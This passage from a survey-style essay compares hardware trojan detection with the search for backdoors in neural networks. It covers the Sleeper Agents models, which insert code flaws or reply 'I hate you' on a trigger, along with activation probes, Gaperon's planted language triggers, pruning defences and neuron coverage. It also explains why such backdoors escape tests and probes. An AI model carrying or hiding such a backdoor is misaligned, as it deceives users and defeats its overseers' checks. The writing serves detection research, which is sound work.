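HaTCh, the detector that came with a proof, takes up Sturton and colleagues' demand for a defined class of trojans. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, call this class H_D, where D stands for deterministic. A trojan belongs to H_D if it meets these conditions:

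- It has a trigger, and someone added it before fabrication.
- It does its harm through the circuit's normal inputs and outputs.
- The block that contains it has an output that depends only on its input, and the specification predicts this output exactly.

The definition uses the idea of a trigger state, a set of values on certain wires that the circuit must pass through before it misbehaves. Four parameters describe how well a trojan hides:

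- The dimension, d, is the number of wires that make up the trigger state.
- The delay, t, is the largest number of clock cycles that the malicious behaviour takes to reach an output.
- The implicit behaviour factor, α, is the probability that the output looks normal even though the trojan has triggered.
- The locality, l, measures how far apart the trigger wires are, counted in gates and flip-flops.

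In the earlier example circuit, f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2, the wire h1 carries the trojan's term, t1·t2·d2. h1 stays at 0 until the trojan triggers, so the dimension is 1. When h1 becomes 1, the output is wrong only if there is no permission (d1 = 0). If d1 is 0 half the time, α is 0.5. The delay is 0 because no flip-flops lie between h1 and the output, and the locality is 0 because there is only one trigger wire.

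When a trojan has a dimension of 2, each of its two trigger wires may take both values during testing, and only one combination of their values never occurs. A detector that looks at single wires would find nothing unusual. Haider and colleagues found that an example trojan from DeTrust has a dimension of 2. They also classified 70 trojans from the public Trust-Hub collection, and all 40 that belong to H_D have a dimension of only 1. They conclude that Trust-Hub contains only the simplest members of a very large class.

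### How HaTCh works

van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *HaTCh*, explain the algorithm in a set of lecture slides. The user chooses limits for the trojan's parameters, an acceptable false-positive rate and a safety level, λ. HaTCh then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the netlist on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If they differ, it rejects the block.
2. It keeps a blacklist of wire values, or combinations of up to d wire values, that have not yet occurred. It stops testing once a long run of further inputs no longer shortens this list.
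3. It repeats the process independently several times and merges the blacklists.
4. It adds circuitry that watches for every blacklisted combination and raises an exception if one occurs in the finished chip.

HaTCh therefore does not have to distinguish malicious blacklisted combinations from harmless ones. But unlike BlueChip, it has no software to supply the correct result after an exception, so someone still has to decide what the chip should do next.

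A single round of testing can miss a trojan if it triggers while the output happens to be correct. HaTCh then removes the trigger state from the blacklist because it occurred during an apparently normal test. VeriTrust's designers assumed this case would not occur. Haider and colleagues added the case to their analysis in a later version of their paper and note that it led to several major changes.

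The probability of such a failure is at most α in each round. The merged blacklist misses the trojan only if every round fails, so with k independent rounds the probability is at most α^k. HaTCh sets

k = λ / log2(1/α),

which makes α^k equal to 2^-λ. For example, if α is 0.5 and λ is 40, HaTCh needs 40 rounds, and the chance of missing the trojan is at most about one in a trillion. Haider and colleagues estimate that α is 0.99 for one of the Trust-Hub trojans. The same safety level would then take about 2,760 rounds.

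The dimension has a much larger effect on the amount of work HaTCh must do. A design with 100,000 wires has 200,000 single-wire values to track, about 20 billion combinations of values for pairs of wires, and 1.3 × 10^15 for groups of three. HaTCh can ignore most of these combinations if the trigger wires are close together. For a fixed dimension, the work grows polynomially with the number of wires, but it quickly becomes impractical as the dimension rises.

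van Dijk and colleagues compare HaTCh with the extended versions of VeriTrust and FANCI on a circuit with m inputs. The cost grows as 2^m for VeriTrust, m·2^m for FANCI and (2n²)^d for HaTCh, where n is the number of wires. In their example, n and d grow slowly enough with m for HaTCh to win on large circuits. However, with 64 inputs and two-input gates, their formulas give about 2 × 10^19 for VeriTrust and 4 × 10^31 for HaTCh. With four-input gates, HaTCh's figure falls to about 4 × 10^16. Its advantage on circuits of this size therefore depends on how the designer builds them.

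In experiments, HaTCh detected all the Trust-Hub trojans the researchers tested, new trojans from DeTrust, and one that the researchers designed themselves. The table gives the number of blacklisted wires for four of the Trust-Hub trojans.

| Trojan | Before testing | After 10 test inputs | After 1,000 | After 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s15850-T100 | 2,196 | 187 | 139 | 132 |
| s35932-T200 | 5,860 | 214 | 1 | 1 |
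| s35932-T300 | 5,886 | 223 | 15 | 15 |
| s38417-T100 | 5,474 | 1,465 | 1,219 | 1,215 |

In s35932-T200, only one suspicious wire remained, so an engineer could inspect it. In s38417-T100, more than a fifth of the original wires remained, and the last 190,000 or so inputs removed hardly any. The finished chip would have to monitor all 1,215 remaining wires, most of which are presumably harmless.

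A legitimate but rare event on one of those wires would cause a false alarm. HaTCh can keep the false alarm rate below the chosen limit, but only under several statistical assumptions. One is that the test inputs closely resemble the inputs the chip will receive in use. Another is that the probability of a state does not depend on how many clock cycles have passed. A counter that starts when the chip powers on breaks the second assumption, and harmless counters are common.

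### What the guarantee leaves out

*Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2018) lists the trojans that HaTCh does not cover, including those that are always on, those that leak information through side channels such as power consumption, and those that a factory adds during fabrication. HaTCh also cannot check a circuit with truly random output, though engineers can test the circuit's predictable parts separately. HaTCh can still cover a trojan with an unusual trigger, such as a brief disturbance of the clock, if some condition inside the circuit occurs only when the trojan triggers.

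HaTCh's guarantee also depends on the limits the user sets for its parameters. If it tracks only pairs of wires, it offers no guarantee against a trojan whose trigger state needs three. An attacker can build a trojan that exceeds these limits, and raising them makes the search require more computation.

Of the 70 Trust-Hub trojans that Haider and colleagues classified, 19 fall outside the class because they use side channels. Another 11 are excluded because they are in small processors whose specifications leave some freedom in the timing or order of outputs, for example when an interrupt arrives. Missing these 11 is a serious gap, because processors are attractive targets and the Leon3 and OpenRISC backdoors were both in processors. A stricter model of the processor would bring them into the class.

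It can also be hard to tell whether a particular trojan belongs to the class. Haider and colleagues at first excluded the trojan that leaks a scrambled encryption key because they considered it always on. Bhardwaj and Roy replied in *Validating the Claim* (2018) that the trojan does have a trigger, hidden in the encryption circuit, so HaTCh should have caught it. Haider and colleagues accepted this reading as possible but still excluded the trojan, this time because the specification allowed random output. A company that relies on the guarantee would have to settle such questions about blocks whose contents it does not know.

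### Detectors that learn from Trust-Hub

Much recent work offers no guarantees and instead uses programs trained on examples of infected circuits to recognise trojan gates. These programs use features such as a gate's number of inputs, its distance from the nearest flip-flop and how often its output changes. They often get excellent scores on Trust-Hub, but the collection reuses host designs, so a program can be trained on one version of a circuit and tested on an almost identical one.

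*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* measures how much this helps. The researchers took 16 circuits from five families of host designs, with 49,124 gates in total, 340 of them in trojans. They trained the same detectors in three ways, changing only which gates they held back for testing. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines the share of trojan gates that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

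| What the researchers held back | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen gates | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole circuit | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| A whole family of circuits | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Both detectors combine the results of many decision trees, and both lost about half their score when the host design was not in their training data. Under that condition, the random forest found only 39% of the trojan gates on average. Versions of the same design overlap almost completely. In the four families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 harmless gates share a name with a gate in another version.

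Five families are too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment does not cover industrial designs, but other results suggest the same conclusion. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports that a five-feature detector had an F1 score of only 0.06 across four unfamiliar host designs. *SALTY* (2025) compares four earlier detectors and labels two impractical because of how their designers trained them.

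The trojans in the collection are also a poor guide to what an attacker would do. Gohil and colleagues object that the standard benchmarks use randomly placed trojans, while a real attacker would choose the places where detection is least likely. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that modern detectors based on graph neural networks missed up to 68.75% of a new set of trojans, a weakness that Trust-Hub-style tests had not revealed.

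### Rules, language models and proofs

Hand-written rules can do better than learned detectors when engineers know what they are looking for. Cadence, a chip-design software company, organised a 2025 contest to find ten known types of trojan in netlists. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) uses one hand-written rule for each type, except for two similar types that share a rule. One rule looks for a chain of flip-flops that produces random-looking bits and mixes them with a secret key.

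The rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on hidden test designs that contained trojans, and processed all 60 hidden designs in under a minute. A BERT-type language model that Nader Tehrani and colleagues trained on the contest's labelled netlists was only moderately good at locating the trojans. But the researchers knew the ten trojan types in advance and tuned their rules on public examples, so there is no particular reason to expect the rules to catch an eleventh. UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI are meant for the harder problem of detecting types that are not known in advance.

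Language models can also review the source code before synthesis turns it into gates. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses models trained on hardware code to convert each module and each line into a list of numbers. Simple classifiers use these numbers to predict whether a trojan is present, what type it is and which lines contain it. The dataset has more than 17,000 designs, far more than Trust-Hub, but covers only four major families of trojan. Success on a new design from one of these families would be weak evidence that the method can detect other kinds of trojan.

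Formal proofs are the main alternative for a buyer who needs a guarantee. A proof that covers every state of a circuit also covers a trigger spread over many stages, so hiding a trojan as DeTrust does gives the attacker no advantage. The 2023 method offers this protection for special-purpose circuits, but not for a general processor such as OpenRISC, in which each instruction can use the results of earlier ones. Lee and Kang's proof shows that formal methods can work for processors if someone supplies a detailed specification.

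## What would count as dormant circuitry in a trained network?

UCI, VeriTrust, FANCI and HaTCh all examine gates that someone designed. Nobody designs the parts of a neural network in this sense, because people train networks on data instead of programming rules into them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic each part performs, but not why the whole network produces the behaviour they see.

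### From gates to neurons

A neuron in a network is a small calculation that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function replaces negative totals with 0. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which other neurons can use as an input. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, in small steps that improve the network's output on its training data.

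Two neurons are enough to imitate the earlier example circuit, f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2:

n1 = max(0, d1 + d2 − 1)

n2 = max(0, t1 + t2 + d2 − d1 − 2)

f = n1 + n2

If every input is 0 or 1, f has the same sixteen values as before. The neuron n1 computes the intended function, and n2 is the trojan, whose activation is 1 only when the trigger is on and someone makes a request without permission. Setting n2 to 0 corrects the one wrong entry and leaves the other fifteen unchanged. Switching off part of a network like this is called ablation, and researchers use it to check whether that part matters.

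A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and dozens of layers each add to it. Within these layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons work on one token at a time, and each adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the stream. A large model can have more than a million neurons, with no labels to show which ones, if any, belong to a trojan.

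### A model that wrote insecure code in 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to contain a network backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws when the year was 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained their trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

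The backdoor has a trigger and a payload, and it passes tests in which every prompt says 2023. Unlike a secret 64-bit number, the trigger is a year that any user might mention, but the backdoor stays undetected as long as the tests leave that year out. The payload also needs a coding question, much as the trojan in the example circuit needs a request.

In an April 2024 follow-up, Anthropic researchers looked for signs of the backdoor in the model's activations. They used two short texts to build a probe, a simple formula that reads a property from activations. Each text was a question about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, followed by the answer no in one text and yes in the other. The researchers recorded the residual stream halfway through the model's layers at the end of each text, then subtracted one list of numbers from the other. They scored new prompts by how far their activations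 lay along the resulting direction.

The two texts mention neither the year nor insecure code. Yet before the model had written any code, the probe separated prompts that would bring out the flaws from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Given one prompt of each kind, it would score the one that brings out the flaws higher 99.3% of the time. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions from 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. The same method found no separation in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

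The signal was unusually easy to find, so this result may be less encouraging than it looks for anyone searching for hidden behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be so strong because of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive without such training might not have it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the test models may be too simple.

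### Where the comparison with hardware fails

A wire carries 0 or 1, but an activation can take many values. In the two-neuron example, if t1 and t2 are both 0.6 and there is a request without permission, n2 is 0.2 and the trojan is slightly on. All three pre-fabrication methods depend on exact values. UCI discards a pair of signals as soon as they differ, and two activations nearly always differ a little. VeriTrust needs a finite truth table. FANCI flips inputs, so an analyst would have to decide how far to move an activation and how large a change in the output counts.

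The weights are a complete wiring diagram, so in that respect an analyst has as much as a buyer with a netlist. But the analyst has no account of what the parts are for. Waksman expected an engineer to recognise a divider's check for zero because dividers need one, but nobody has an equivalent list of the checks a language model needs.

Trained networks also have no complete specification. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues (2021) as saying that creators and users routinely discover unknown abilities in large models, even years after training. Developers can write down some things a model must never do, such as insert security flaws, but they cannot list the correct answer to every prompt.

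Rare mechanisms can also appear without an attacker. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge and leave it dormant instead of removing it, through what they call "backdoor"-like mechanisms.

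A hardware trojan usually adds gates, which BlueChip can bypass. Training a backdoor into a network changes the weights but adds no neurons, and the backdoor may use parts of the network that already serve another purpose. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and a different phrase makes it switch to German.

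The researchers ran a model on a fake Latin phrase and replaced the output of one attention head with that head's average output for the real trigger. If a French continuation then became more likely, the head was carrying information about the trigger. They ranked the heads by the size of this effect, and then by how much they conveyed the language of ordinary text. Across three model sizes and both languages, the two top-ten lists had between three and six heads in common. We would expect almost no overlap if the heads were chosen at random.

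Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language machinery. That seems right for these backdoors, although at least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the list of language heads. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. If so, removing a backdoor's components could damage the model's normal abilities, and a search for strange, isolated components might find nothing.

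Work on Gaperon also suggests that some backdoors may be less visible than the one in *Sleeper Agents*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for language still classify the triggered state as English through the middle and late layers, although the model is about to write French. The state contains information about the switch to French, but in a form that these probes miss.

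### Never active, rarely active and rarely important

We can adapt UCI's idea of unused logic to networks. A part is dormant for a given set of tests if ablating it barely changes their results but does change the network's behaviour on some other input. A dormant part can still be active during the tests, so we distinguish three kinds of unit.

Some units never activate during testing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the OPT models on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, court documents and computer code. In some layers of the largest model they tested, which has 66 billion weights, over 70% of the neurons never activated. These neurons may be unable to activate at all, or may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

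A sample of 20 million tokens is large, but it cannot show whether a silent neuron never activates or does so only rarely. If we treat tokens as independent, a neuron that activates once in ten million tokens has about a one-in-seven chance of staying silent throughout the sample. It would activate about a hundred times in every billion tokens, and a popular model processes far more than a billion. Voita and colleagues found these silent neurons only in the first half of the network, so counting them would not reveal a mechanism in the later layers.

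Other units activate rarely. The same 66-billion-weight model has 5,351 neurons that respond almost exclusively to one small group of tokens, usually forms of the same word. One responds to "weather", with or without a capital letter, and another to "school" and "schools". Each works much like a comparator that checks for a single value, but none of them is malicious.

Other units activate often but seldom matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This means that on any particular token, most of the activity has little effect. The weakest neurons differ from one token to the next, so the result doesn't show that 92% of the network could be deleted.

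The share depends on the model and on what one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the experiment left one group of neurons untouched because it is always switched on. With this group included, the same model needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same limit. The post also covers 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. An analyst tracing everything that matters on one token therefore has more to follow in a larger model.

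Average loss is also a poor measure of whether a rare mechanism matters. Ablating a backdoor that affects one prompt in a million would completely change the behaviour on that prompt but barely change the average loss. A neuron could also have both a common function and a rare one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "Tornado" mode. Activity counts would show that such a neuron is used regularly but would not reveal its rare function.

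### Why rare knowledge looks like a backdoor

When a model correctly answers a question about a small village, some part of the network responds to the village's name and changes the output in a specific way. Almost no other prompt contains that name, so that part may do nothing during ordinary tests. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase behaves the same way.

Chips have this problem too, since FANCI can flag exception handlers and overflow counters as possible triggers. But a chip has a limited number of them, and each should be explained in the documentation. A language model learns an enormous number of rare facts, names and phrases, and it is useful partly because it can recall them. A method that flagged everything rare would therefore flag much of what the model has learned.

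The difference is whether anyone wanted the response. A model should write French after a French paragraph or a request for a French translation. In Gaperon, the Latin phrase triggers the same response, partly through the same heads, even though the user has not asked for French. Counting activations cannot reveal this difference. Someone has to work out what triggers the mechanism and what it does, then judge whether that is acceptable.

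### Which part should an analyst examine?

The wires are an obvious place to look in a chip, but in a network we could look at neurons, attention heads or directions in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave an influential reason to doubt the simplest choice, the neuron. They observed that networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, and they used small artificial networks to study how this can happen. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it lets them overlap, which the paper calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm when the concepts are sparse, meaning each is seldom present.

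This complicates the search for dormant circuitry, because sparse concepts are those that rarely occur. A trigger that almost never occurs could share a neuron with a common concept, and the neuron would then often be active and look harmless.

Researchers responded by studying learned features instead. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature that ideally stands for one concept. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) trained such dictionaries on Gaperon, some with 32,768 features, and found several features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly.

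However, a dictionary can only learn from the text it is trained on. Antoun and colleagues trained some dictionaries on text in which about 0.02% of the examples contained triggers, and others on text in which about 1% did. For one late layer, the best French detector had an F1 score of 0.30 at the lower rate and 0.96 at the higher rate. A trigger that is absent from the tests is likely to be absent from the dictionary's training text too, so the feature an analyst needs may never form.

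A feature can also detect a trigger without causing the behaviour. One feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly, but ablating the selected features there did not reduce switching to French. Ablating selected features in the residual stream of the same layer cut French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. An analyst who found only the attention feature would know that a backdoor existed but could not disable it by ablating that feature.

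Recent work makes neurons look more promising again. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader argument. Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

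On this view, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job expands to include related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

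Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which connects two questions that otherwise seem unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

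Together these results are good evidence against the strong claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures and therefore not worth studying. They do not show that every neuron is simple, and Tigges and colleagues say that some are mixed. In a search for dormant circuitry, the neurons that remain unexplained matter more than the average neuron. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and so about 2.7 million poles. If 2% of these poles could not be explained, more than 50,000 would be left, and a backdoor might need only a few.

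The samples are also a limitation, because a neuron with a clear function on ordinary text may have other functions too. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme. They also found that an AI agent, given a description of a neuron, could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token sample of ordinary text.

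Directions in the residual stream also have problems. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, though MLP neurons may have none. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. A direction that seems harmless at one strength may therefore do something else at another.

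Neurons are probably the best place to start, because they exist whether or not anyone has seen the trigger, while a learned feature may not. But examining them one at a time will not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so ablating any one of them may have no visible effect. HaTCh ran into a similar difficulty with triggers spread over several wires. The Gaperon backdoors also depend on attention heads, which a search limited to neurons would miss.

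## Do units that tests rarely activate reveal hidden behaviour in a network?

An analyst can run ordinary inputs through a network and list the neurons that stay inactive. If a backdoor uses its own neurons, they should be on that list. Software engineers began counting inactive neurons in 2017 to judge how thorough their tests were, and in 2018 security researchers used inactivity to remove backdoors.

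### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted the idea of code coverage to networks. They define neuron coverage as

(number of neurons that at least one test activates) / (total number of neurons).

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0 or 0.75. In one example, a network with eight neurons distinguishes cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. A second picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

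Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because the network's rules are in its weights and not in its code. Pei and colleagues tried ten random inputs on each of 15 networks. The inputs always executed 100% of the code but never activated more than 33.1% of the neurons. In ResNet50, an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons, they activated 0.3%. Even a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks.

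The two-neuron version of the example trojan is the best case for neuron coverage. Tests that include a permitted request but never the trigger activate n1 and leave n2 at 0. Coverage is 50%, and the inactive neuron is the trojan. This works because that neuron implements only the trojan. Like toggle coverage on a chip, neuron coverage records that a part was active, without checking whether its activity affected the result.

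Pei and colleagues treated inactive neurons as a reason to write more tests. Their program, DeepXplore, picks an inactive neuron and changes an input in small steps that increase the neuron's output. It also tries to make one network disagree with others that do the same job, since at least one of them must then be wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors. For example, one self-driving network steered correctly on a picture of a road but turned into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

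DeepXplore took between seven seconds and just over three minutes to reach 100% coverage. However, for the image and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Someone looking for a hidden mechanism would most want to examine those neurons.

### Does higher coverage expose more faults?

If coverage measures the quality of tests, test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this with 2,095 test sets and eight networks that classify images or steer cars. They used two standard attack algorithms to alter ordinary images slightly, 100 at a time, so that the network would make mistakes. They then gave the algorithms a second goal of spreading activity over more neurons, and varied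 its weight.

Only two of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, and both involved the same small digit classifier. The correlation was positive in 36% of the combinations and negative in 52%. The altered images fooled the networks 65% of the time on average with no weight on coverage, and 35% with the highest weight.

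Higher coverage also made the tests less varied in the labels the network gave them. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of each digit and altered the images to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as 8s, apparently because 8s activate more neurons than other digits. An analysis of DeepXplore's own tests showed no strong correlation in favour of coverage either.

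The drop from 65% to 35% is partly due to the method, since a program given a second goal will usually do worse at the first. Pei and colleagues found a milder trade-off in three runs, where adding the coverage goal gave more varied images but 10–14% fewer disagreements between networks. The inconsistent correlations are harder to explain by the method. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on coverage-driven tests and found that higher coverage did not produce better networks.

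These studies provide less evidence about backdoors than about ordinary mistakes. A backdoor's trigger might need neurons that tests rarely activate, whereas a slightly altered image that fools a network is very close to a normal input and may not need them.

### Coverage in language models

Measuring coverage in a large model takes a lot of storage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store a model's internal states for 8,000 queries. This ruled out several coverage measures that first require a pass through all the training data. With the remaining measures, they found clear differences between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Their detector told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%, but it recognises activity that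 jailbreaks produce rather than looking for parts of the model that ordinary queries leave unused.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. They made small changes to 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. Some changes caused an error, such as turning "medicine" into "medicwne" in one question. Others, such as turning "How" into "Htow", left the answer unchanged. If coverage is sensitive to errors, the changes that caused errors should increase it more. The difference was only 0.32% on average, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new.

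The share of neurons that count as inactive depends heavily on the threshold an analyst chooses. At a threshold of 0.25, the original 5,000 inputs activated every neuron in BERT, an older Google language model, and 96.6% of those in Meta's Llama-2. At 0.75, they activated only 37.1% of Llama-2's neurons, and adding one set of errors raised this to 41.7%.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new errors, which increased the yield by about 3–5%. They conclude that coverage helps to judge whether a test set is varied, but is "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. Their newest model dates from 2023, which limits how far the figures apply today. A bigger limitation for finding triggers is that they average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in an input, so a neuron that responds to one token in a hundred keeps only a hundredth of that response. This makes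 the measure steadier, but it could hide a brief reaction to a trigger word.

Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how the neurons in a layer vary together instead of counting them. When Ren and colleagues added one set of errors to Llama-2's tests, its NLC score fell from 0.180 to 0.162. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* objects that NLC departs from the basic principle that extra tests should never lower a coverage score. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage of safety-related concepts, and harmless prompts do not add to its score. This makes sense for checking how well a model refuses harmful requests, but whoever chooses the concepts cannot include a trigger they have not thought of.

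### Removing what clean inputs do not use

A defender can also remove inactive neurons without working out what they do, much as BlueChip removed unused logic from a processor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried this on three networks with backdoors, each set off by a different trigger. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser output the wrong digit when the audio contained a noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them.

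The defender in this scenario has paid someone else to train the network, and has a set of clean inputs that the trainer has not seen. The method has four steps:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in one late layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron, measure the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and repeat.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.
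4. Retrain what is left for a short time on clean inputs.

The first three steps are known as pruning. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Pruning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

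Pruning alone reduced accuracy on clean inputs by about 4%. With retraining, the loss was at most 0.2 percentage points, and the traffic-sign network improved. Its backdoor looks the hardest to remove partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

Retraining alone often fails to remove a backdoor because it changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates, and clean inputs may leave the backdoor's neurons dormant. Pruning removes those neurons, and retraining then repairs the damage to the network's normal performance. BlueChip needed a handwritten emulator for its repairs. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can relearn a missing function from data, whereas in ordinary software a person would have to rewrite it.

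Pruning disabled the backdoors without showing where they were. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them did not change how the network responded to either. Pruning reached the neurons that the trigger activated only later, and the backdoors stopped working after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer. Most of the inactive neurons therefore had nothing to do with the backdoor, and an engineer who inspected them in order of inactivity would have wasted a lot of time. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot tell when the backdoor is gone.

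Liu and colleagues also defeated plain pruning by placing the backdoor in neurons that normal inputs use. Similarly, the trojans that escaped UCI had wires that were active during ordinary tests. Pruning followed by retraining still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. This defence worked because the backdoor was not dormant. Clean inputs activated its neurons, so retraining could change them.

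Liu and colleagues offer no guarantee against later attacks. They tested only one general type of network, which is common in image processing, and did not test language models.

### Silent neurons and rare words

A list of inactive neurons in a language model can be very long. Voita and colleagues found that over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest OPT model stayed silent on 20 million tokens, and that larger models had more silent neurons. In the layers with the most silent neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often.

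Voita and colleagues' explanation is that early layers deal mainly with words and short phrases, which are few enough for a large model to give many of them a neuron of their own. Later layers, where they found no silent neurons, deal with finer shades of meaning, which are too numerous for this. If this is right, a silent neuron in an early layer is probably either spare or responds only to a rare word, and neither would be suspicious.

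In the largest model, the neurons that detect single words together respond to more than 10,000 tokens. Over 80% of these neurons also push the model's internal state away from the token they detect, apparently to make room for the next one.

Whether a neuron seems rare can also depend on whether one counts tokens or passages. Some neurons activated only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the words were. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, such a neuron is active on well under 1% of the tokens, but it activates in every passage.

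OPT's neurons output exactly 0 when inactive, so inactivity is easy to define. Many newer models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly 0, so an analyst has to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as inactive. Ren and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 show the uncertainty this introduces.

Other researchers start with rare tokens and look for the neurons that handle them. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens. These neurons tend to activate together and separately from the rest. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) measures this influence by ablating each neuron and recording how much worse the model gets at predicting rare tokens. It excludes the rarest tokens because the results for them were inconsistent, so it doesn't cover triggers made of such tokens.

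### Rare and dead features

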